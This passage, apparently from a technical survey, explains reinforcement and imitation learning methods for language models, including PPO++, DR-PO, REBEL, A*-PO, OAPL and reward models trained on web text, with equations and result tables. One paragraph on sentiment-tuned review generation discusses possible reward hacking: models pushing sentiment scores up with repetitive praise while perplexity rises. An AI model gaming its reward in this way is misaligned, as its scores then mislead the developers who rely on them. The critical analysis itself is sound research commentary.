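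The theory explains why AggreVaTeD comes first. If training succeeds and the learner is able to represent the guide's policy, AggreVaTeD produces a policy at least as good as the guide, and better wherever changing a single token would have improved the guide's text. But the guide's ability to finish a text still limits what the learner can discover. PPO++ has a more ambitious guarantee, which compares the learner with the best possible policy. If V is the expected score, then up to a constant factor

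V(learner) ≥ V(best) − H²Mε,

where H is the maximum length and ε is the average gain still available from changing one token. M is the largest ratio between the best policy's chance of reaching a prefix and the guide's. If the best policy writes some opening 1% of the time and the guide 0.1%, M is at least 10. If the guide never writes it, M is infinite and the guarantee is empty. For a 50-token summary H² is 2,500, so the bound says more about what a good guide must cover than about any actual score.

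### What the guide added

In every experiment, the guide was the supervised model from which the learner started. PPO also starts from that model and keeps a copy of it for the KL penalty, so all the methods had the same information and the comparison was fair. Chang and colleagues write that GPT-4 or a human expert could also serve as the guide. Either would be a more appealing choice, but they tested neither.

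The table gives averages over three runs. CIDEr-D and SPICE compare the CommonGen sentences with human-written ones, and the reward combined the two scores.

| Method | Reviews: sentiment | Reviews: perplexity | CommonGen: CIDEr-D | CommonGen: SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.55 | 35.7 | 14.32 | 31.73 |
| PPO | 0.97 | 44.9 | 16.91 | 32.61 |
| PPO++ | 0.97 | 44.8 | 16.94 | 32.75 |
| AggreVaTeD | 0.95 | 52.6 | 16.90 | 32.44 |
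| LOLS | 0.93 | 53.3 | 16.91 | 32.80 |
| D²LOLS | 0.97 | 43.9 | 16.96 | 32.83 |

Reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the improvement, and the guide added little. D²LOLS leads or ties on every measure except supervised perplexity, but its 0.05 advantage over PPO in CIDEr-D is smaller than the 0.29 by which PPO's results varied between runs. The guide may matter more on hard prompts. When prompts had more than three words to include, all the methods did worse, but D²LOLS's scores fell the least.

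The review scores need some caution because Ramamurthy and colleagues had called a sentiment of 0.838 with a perplexity of 41.9 reward hacking, and every reinforcement learning method here has both a higher sentiment and a higher perplexity. The untrained and supervised models have almost the same perplexities in the two papers, so the figures seem comparable. Sample continuations include "One of my favorite movies of all time" and similar praise, and no human raters checked the reviews for coherence. The KL penalty was very weak in these runs. The models kept to ordinary language mainly because another term in the objective rewarded them for predicting the reference texts. Perplexity rose sharply when Chang and colleagues weakened that term, whereas changing the KL penalty made little difference.

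The third task, TL;DR, was to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries. The learner was GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. Another language model, Llama2-13B-chat, judged how often the summaries beat the human-written references. In the right-hand column, the learner generated eight summaries of each post and the reward model selected one.

| Method | Win rate, one summary | Win rate, best of eight |
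|---|---|---|
| Supervised (the guide) | 44.3% | 47.6% |
| PPO | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| PPO++ | 55.0% | 60.3% |
| AggreVaTeD | 49.0% | 54.1% |

The results come from a single training run and don't include D²LOLS. With about 6,550 test posts, PPO++'s 0.7-point lead in the middle column could be due to chance. The 2.8-point lead with eight summaries is harder to explain by the choice of posts, though a second run might have changed it. AggreVaTeD beat its guide, as the theory predicts, but scored well below PPO.

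### Restarting from human text

A guide is unnecessary if good prefixes already exist. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) takes them from data that developers have already collected. The abstract describes this data as answers that labellers preferred, but the summarisation experiments used human-written reference summaries. The method, DR-PO, picks a reference summary, cuts it at a random point, has the current model finish it and scores the result with the reward model. The update is ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. Unlike PPO++, DR-PO does not need to generate the roll-in.

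On TL;DR, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as judge, DR-PO's summaries beat the human references 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for PPO and 31.6% for the supervised model. DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on people's choices between pairs of responses without a separate reward model, reached 52.6%. These are averages over three runs on 600 posts, and the gap between DR-PO and PPO is several times the variation between runs. DR-PO moved about as far from the supervised model as PPO did, with a KL divergence of 16.8 against 16.3, so greater drift doesn't explain its higher score. However, the comparison is less even than the one with PPO++, because only DR-PO kept using the reference summaries during reinforcement learning, although all the methods started from a model trained on them.

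Chang and colleagues also varied the share of training texts that began from a human prefix. In one run each, the win rate was 60.7% with none, 61.7% with a quarter, 66.5% with half, 64.3% with three quarters and 68.5% with all. It is surprising that using human prefixes every time did best, because in LOLS the learner did the roll-ins to practise recovering from its own mistakes. A likely explanation is that the learner had little opportunity to make mistakes here, because the model could already write a decent opening, the summaries had at most 53 tokens, and the KL penalty kept the learner close to where it began. The result may not hold for long responses, where early mistakes can compound more.

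DR-PO has a proof that it can match any policy that the data "covers". The theorem uses the ratio of each possible response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the supervised model. The number of human comparisons needed grows in proportion to the largest ratio. If the target policy makes each token of a 50-token response 1.1 times as likely, that response's ratio is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If each token is twice as likely, the ratio is about 10¹⁵ and the guarantee has no practical value. Coverage matters because a reward model trained on mediocre responses may not give an excellent one a high score. The proof also assumes that the prefixes come from the supervised model, but the summarisation experiments took them from people.

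Chang and colleagues also tested the model on news articles without further training, to check that it hadn't merely learned the style of Reddit summaries. DR-PO did best but won only 12.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries, against 10.5% for a model with supervised training on news summaries, 8.5% for PPO and 6.0% for DPO. DR-PO also beat the other methods on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, at model sizes from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

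### A user who edits the draft

All these methods use feedback during training, but the model then writes without it. In *Interactive Text Generation* (2023), Faltings, Galley, Brantley and colleagues train a model to take corrections while it writes. A simulated user is given a goal sentence that the model can't see. The user makes a few one-word insertions, deletions or substitutions, the model revises the whole draft, and the two continue taking turns.

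In one example, the goal was "The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) begins again after a two-year shutdown." The user first supplied only "(LHC)", and the model wrote a sentence about a Mars space telescope. After three more rounds of edits, the model wrote "The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) will end a two-year shutdown."

Training follows DAgger, and in every state the expert's answer is the goal sentence. This expert is always available, but only because the simulator has access to the goal.

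Faltings and colleagues isolated the value of taking turns by giving every system six user edits per sentence. Spreading the edits over three rounds, instead of giving them all at the start, raised BLEU by about 7 points. On 1,000 test sentences, human judges found the interactive version closer in meaning to the goal in 53.5% of judgements and the other version closer in 36.9%. They found the interactive version more fluent slightly less often, 40.9% against 44.0%, perhaps because repeated revision leaves awkward joins.

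The model's success depended on which simulated user it trained with. It reached a BLEU score of 0.76 after training with one that chose the most informative words, and 0.66 after training with one restricted in the same way as the test user. Real users might differ from both. The simulated user works toward a fixed sentence and never makes a mistaken edit, whereas people often work out what they want by reading a draft. Counting edits also ignores the effort of reading three drafts instead of one. Faltings and colleagues leave the behaviour of real users and texts longer than 64 tokens to later work.

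## Simpler training methods and cheaper rewards, 2024 to 2026

PPO takes a lot of computing resources, with or without a guide, partly because its critic is often as large as the model being trained. From 2024, Brantley, Sun and their co-authors worked on replacing much of PPO with regression, in which training reduces the squared difference between a predicted number and a target. Brantley also worked on other subjects in this period, and wrote *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) with Giovanni Monea, Nathan Godey and Yoav Artzi. The Kempner Institute's *Research Roundup* (2026) listed that paper under interpretability and AI theory in July 2026.

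### Regression on pairs of responses

In REBEL (2024), Gao, Chang and colleagues, including Brantley, sample two responses y and y′ to the same prompt and score both. They then train the new policy π so that

β [ln (π(y | x)/π_old(y | x)) − ln (π(y′ | x)/π_old(y′ | x))] ≈ r(x, y) − r(x, y′),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The left side measures how much more the log-probability of y has risen than that of y′. If the rewards are 7 and 5 and β is 1, y should become e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to y′ as before. REBEL needs no critic, because comparing two responses requires no estimate of the expected score.

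REFUEL (2024) extends the idea to conversations. A chatbot that trains only on the last reply in another model's conversations never trains on the situations its own earlier replies create, so it faces covariate shift again. REFUEL addresses this with learning to search, treating whole replies as the actions. The current model conducts the conversation up to a random turn, writes two alternative replies there and continues the conversation from each. The regression then fits the difference between the two replies' log-probability changes to the difference in later reward.

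### The best policy under a KL penalty

The next two methods, A*-PO and OAPL, rest on a formula for the best policy. Let π₀ be the policy that the KL penalty refers to. The aim is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of π from π₀. Define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from π₀, and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

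β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. So π* is the best policy, and the best achievable value is V*(x) = β ln Z(x). Taking logarithms in the definition of π* gives

β ln (π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) = r(x, y) − V*(x).

The right side is the optimal advantage, which compares a response with the best achievable value instead of the current model's average. Writing this equation for two responses and subtracting one equation from the other cancels V* and leaves REBEL's rule. Keeping V* lets the program learn from one response at a time, but it then has to estimate V*. It can do this using only samples from π₀, by averaging exp(r/β) over them, taking the logarithm and multiplying by β.

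Suppose π₀ answers a maths problem four times, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and β is 1. The estimated value is ln((e + 3)/4), or about 0.36. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.64, so its probability should rise by a factor of e^0.64, or about 1.9. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.36, so its probability should fall to about 0.7 of its former level. If the samples reflect the model's true success rate of 25%, the new rate should be about 48%. With β at 0.1, the correct answer's probability would rise by a factor of almost 4, and the probability of a wrong answer would fall almost to zero.

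If all four answers are wrong, the estimated value is 0 and so is every advantage. The regression then trains the model to keep their probabilities unchanged. The same happens if all four are right, since the estimated value is then 1.

### A*-PO: estimating the value in advance

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025; authors listed alphabetically) presents A*-PO, an algorithm with two stages. In the first, the original model answers every training problem eight times, and the algorithm uses those answers to estimate V* for each problem. This stage involves no training, so it can use fast generation software. In the second, the current model writes one new answer per problem, and the algorithm reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation above.

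The main comparison was with PPO, REBEL and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO also has no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and calculates each one's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average. The table shows results for a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, trained on competition problems from the MATH dataset. Before this training, the model solved 62.8% of the test problems.

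| Method | Training hours | Peak share of GPU memory | KL from original model | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8% | 0.133 | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8% | 0.172 | 73.2% |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8% | 0.124 | 74.6% |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 76.6% | 0.078 | 76.2% |

A*-PO took a little over half as long to train as PPO and GRPO, even counting its first stage. Its accuracy lead over REBEL amounts to eight problems out of 500, and it had no such lead with smaller models. According to the abstract, A*-PO uses over 30% less memory than all three other methods. In the MATH experiments, the saving was that large only against REBEL on the two smaller models, and GRPO used about as much memory as A*-PO. GRPO used just two responses per prompt, which makes the group average a very noisy baseline. Larger groups might have raised its accuracy, but training would have taken even longer.

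On longer reasoning problems, with responses of up to about 16,000 tokens, A*-PO took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO. A*-PO and PPO had almost the same average accuracy on four competition sets, at 21.6% and 21.5%. But with 32 attempts per problem, the PPO model solved 55.0% of problems at least once, while the A*-PO model solved 50.8%.

The experiments depart from the derivation by using two values of β, 0.5 to estimate V* and 0.001 in the regression. Dividing an advantage of 0.64 by 0.001 gives a target of multiplying a correct answer's probability by e^640. This is impossible if correct answers already make up a quarter of the model's output, because their total probability can at most quadruple. The target therefore sets the direction of each update, but the model can't reach it. As long as the penalty term stays small, the update is nearly the same as in REINFORCE,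 a 1992 method that changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage.

Brantley and colleagues prove that A*-PO approaches the best policy without special exploration if the original model has some minimum chance of solving each problem and the learner can represent the best policy. The first condition resembles the coverage requirement for DR-PO, which restarts generation from human text. In practice, training on problems the model never solves mostly wastes time. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Gao (2025) reports that dropping every problem with eight wrong answers cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy.

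The choice of training prompts also matters in *p1* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to write a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. On reasoning tasks, training on the full set of prompts left performance close to the base model's, while training on a small selected subset clearly improved it. Training on a single prompt led to overfitting. On an instruction-following test, whose prompts are more alike, the full set worked better.

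### OAPL: learning from an older copy

A*-PO's second stage is on-policy in theory. Large training runs usually use an inference engine, which holds one copy of the model and generates responses quickly, and a trainer, which updates another copy. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that the two copies can give the same text different probabilities even when their weights are identical. If the engine and trainer run at the same time, the engine's weights also lag behind the trainer's.

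The usual correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the trainer to its probability under the engine. A token with a probability of 0.2 in the trainer and 0.1 in the engine counts double. These ratios become unreliable as the copies diverge, so developers clip them or discard the most outdated data.

OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy), which Brantley co-wrote, instead uses the engine's policy as π₀:

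1. Copy the trainer's weights to the engine.
2. The engine writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the program estimates V* from their rewards.
3. The trainer reduces A*-PO's squared error on those responses, using the probabilities that the engine gave them.
4. After L updates, discard the responses and return to the first step.

With the right value of V*, the best policy has zero squared error on every response, regardless of which policy generated it. Responses from an older copy therefore need no importance weights. The method still gets no direct training signal about solutions that the engine never samples.

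Copying the weights also changes the policy from which the KL penalty measures distance. In the worked example, solving the first round exactly raises the success rate from 25% to about 48%. A second round raises it to about 71%, and a third to 87%. Each round penalises only the distance from the previous round's policy, so nothing in the objective keeps the final model close to the original. Ritter and colleagues chose this deliberately, since their only goal was to maximise the reward.

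They first trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, and tested it on three mathematics competitions from 2025. OAPL copied the weights every 50 updates. The GRPO baseline used importance sampling, and its data was at most one update old. OAPL scored higher on all three competitions, whether the models had one, five or ten attempts per problem. It also remained stable when the interval rose to 100 updates. GRPO's outputs became much less varied during training, while OAPL's did not. This variety probably helped when the models had many attempts, because repeating a wrong answer does not make a correct one more likely.

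In these tests, both trained models stayed ahead of the original model at up to 256 attempts. Other researchers have argued that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. If so, the original should catch up when given enough attempts.

The comparison does not show how GRPO would do at a lag of 50, because nobody ran it at that lag. The missing run also makes it harder to explain the varied outputs, which Ritter and colleagues attribute partly to copying the weights so rarely. The reported scores average each run's best accuracy during training, which inflates the results for both methods, particularly one whose accuracy fluctuates. OAPL also benefited from a search over four combinations of its two β values.

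The code experiment went much further off-policy. A 14-billion-parameter model generated eight answers to every problem in the training set of DeepCoder, an openly available coding model trained with a version of GRPO. After removing problems with no correct answer, the researchers trained the model on this fixed set for about 400 updates. They then generated new answers to 4,000 of the problems and trained on those for four more passes. On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the resulting model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder at every number of attempts. It used about 200,000 training samples, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early samples count as half.

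Ritter and colleagues report the best of four checkpoints on the test problems, which gives OAPL a small advantage. They tried to match DeepCoder's settings but could not reproduce its published accuracy of 60.6%, and compared OAPL with the lower score they obtained. The two models' training recipes also differed, so the threefold saving can't be credited to the regression loss alone.

### How far off-policy can training go?

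Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, question whether GRPO and related methods were ever purely on-policy. They derive a simple version, REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline, without assuming that the data came from the current model. The derivation leads to two principles for training on older data, which are limiting how far each update moves the policy and deliberately choosing or weighting the data. OAPL's penalty fits the first, and its removal of unsolved coding problems fits the second. With a β of 0.001 in the regression, OAPL's updates are also close to those of REINFORCE. The contrast between an off-policy OAPL and an on-policy GRPO is therefore less sharp than it first appears, though OAPL estimates the baseline differently.

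OAPL was stable in some later tests but not in others. *KARL* (2026) used it to train large mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Such models have often needed extra fixes under GRPO, but OAPL trained them stably without any. With OAPL, the developers could also reuse one batch of responses across several training runs while they tuned the settings. But *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) reports that OAPL became unstable on Qwen3-8B when β was small or the data was very old. A modified objective called Lambert remained stable in both cases.

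The disagreement may come from how β enters the value estimate. If β is 0.001 throughout, the estimated value in the four-answer example is 0.9986. The correct answer then has an advantage of almost zero and each wrong answer has one of nearly −1, so training consists almost entirely of making wrong answers less likely. Ritter and colleagues avoided this by using 1 for the value estimate and 0.001 only in the regression. The Lambert comparison gives a single β for each run, so the collapse it found at small β may not apply to OAPL with Ritter and colleagues' settings. The instability with very old data is harder to dismiss, since OAPL's main claimed advantage is that it tolerates such data.

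### One score for thousands of tokens

REBEL, A*-PO and OAPL all treat a whole response as one action, so an update pushes the probability of every token in the same direction. If a solution has nine correct steps and an error in the tenth that makes the answer wrong, the update makes all ten steps less likely. SEARN and LOLS were designed to avoid this problem by testing the outcome of each individual choice.

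The formula for the best policy does contain the missing detail. Suppose half of the model's answers begin with opening A and half with opening B. Half of the answers that begin with A are correct and none of those that begin with B are, so 25% are correct overall. With β at 1, the value after A is ln((e + 1)/2), or 0.62, and the value after B is 0. The starting value is 0.36, so opening A has an advantage of 0.26 and should become 1.3 times as likely. A correct ending after A should become 1.46 times as likely. The product of these two factors is 1.9, the same factor that the whole-response calculation gave for a correct answer.

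A method that scores whole responses can find this division of credit only by averaging over many samples. Among four typical answers, opening A appears in one correct answer and one wrong one, which contribute 0.64 and −0.36, so its probability rises. Opening B appears in two wrong answers, so its probability falls. A few samples are enough when there is one opening and two outcomes. But when solutions are 10,000 tokens long, hardly any two share more than their first few lines, and the average becomes very noisy.

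Q♯ (2025), by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, including Brantley, is a token-level alternative that learns the value of continuing from each prefix and uses it to adjust the original model's next-token probabilities. It requires a separate value model, the kind of computational overhead that A*-PO was designed to remove. Ritter and colleagues suggest learned value functions as a next step to improve credit assignment.

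### Reward models without human labels

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem or run a piece of code, but scoring a summary requires a reward model and labelled comparisons to train it. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (2026), Fan, Li and colleagues, including Brantley, replace these comparisons with ordinary web text.

They cut mathematical web pages into passages of 1,536 tokens and split each into a prefix of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024. In a batch of 32 passages, the reward model scores every prefix with every continuation. Training raises the score of the true continuation above those of the other 31, so one batch supplies 992 comparisons without anyone labelling anything. For each comparison, the loss is

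−ln σ(s_true − s_other),

where s is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the true continuation scores 2 points higher, the model gives it an 88% chance of being the better one, and the loss is 0.13.

The wrong continuations must be hard to reject for the reward model to improve much. When the researchers split passages only at sentence boundaries, each batch mixed unrelated pages, and the model's overall benchmark score rose by 0.8 points. The gain was 7.7 points when they allowed splits in the middle of a sentence, and many wrong continuations then came from elsewhere on the same page.

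These gains are on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better response to a prompt. A Llama model with three billion parameters gained the most, with increases of 16.1 points on mathematics, 5.4 on safety and 7.7 overall. These are peak gains during training, from a starting score of roughly 26%, close to guessing among four responses. After training, the model was still wrong more often than right. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, reached 57.0%.

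The safety gain is surprising because the training text was about mathematics. But the objective only rewards text that fits what came before it, and a harmful answer can fit a harmful request well. A rise of 5.4 points from near chance is weak evidence that the model learned anything about harm in particular, and it may only have become better at recognising coherent responses.

Fan and colleagues then used the Qwen reward model to train other language models with GRPO. This raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MATH from 26.8% to 42.0%. Using the same Qwen model before any reward training, with its scoring layer still random, raised the score to 39.9%, so learning from web text accounts for about 2 of the 15 points gained. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it accounts for about 1 point. Two reward models built from 26 million curated comparisons brought the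 smaller Llama model to 41.9% and 43.9%, so the web-trained model seems to do nearly as well at a fraction of the cost.

The savings also depend on what the method replaces. Fan and colleagues estimate that generating and labelling ten common preference datasets with OpenAI's GPT-4o would cost about $5,700, or less than one cent for each of roughly 849,000 comparisons. Human labels cost far more, but a developer willing to use a language model to judge responses would save little by switching to web text.

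Another experiment tested how well the reward model chose among several answers to the same problem. The training objective depends only on differences between scores, so the scores can grow very large. To prevent this, the researchers added a small penalty on the square of each score, which they call centering. With the penalty, accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose as the reward model chose from more answers, up to 32, and then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at only a few answers and then declined, until picking the top-scored answer was worse than picking one at random.

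Fan and colleagues suspect that a few wrong answers received extremely high scores. A search through more answers is more likely to find them. The RewardBench 2 results gave little indication of this failure. The uncentered model's peak overall gain was 6.4 points, compared with 7.7 for the centered model, but its peaks on mathematics and safety were slightly higher.
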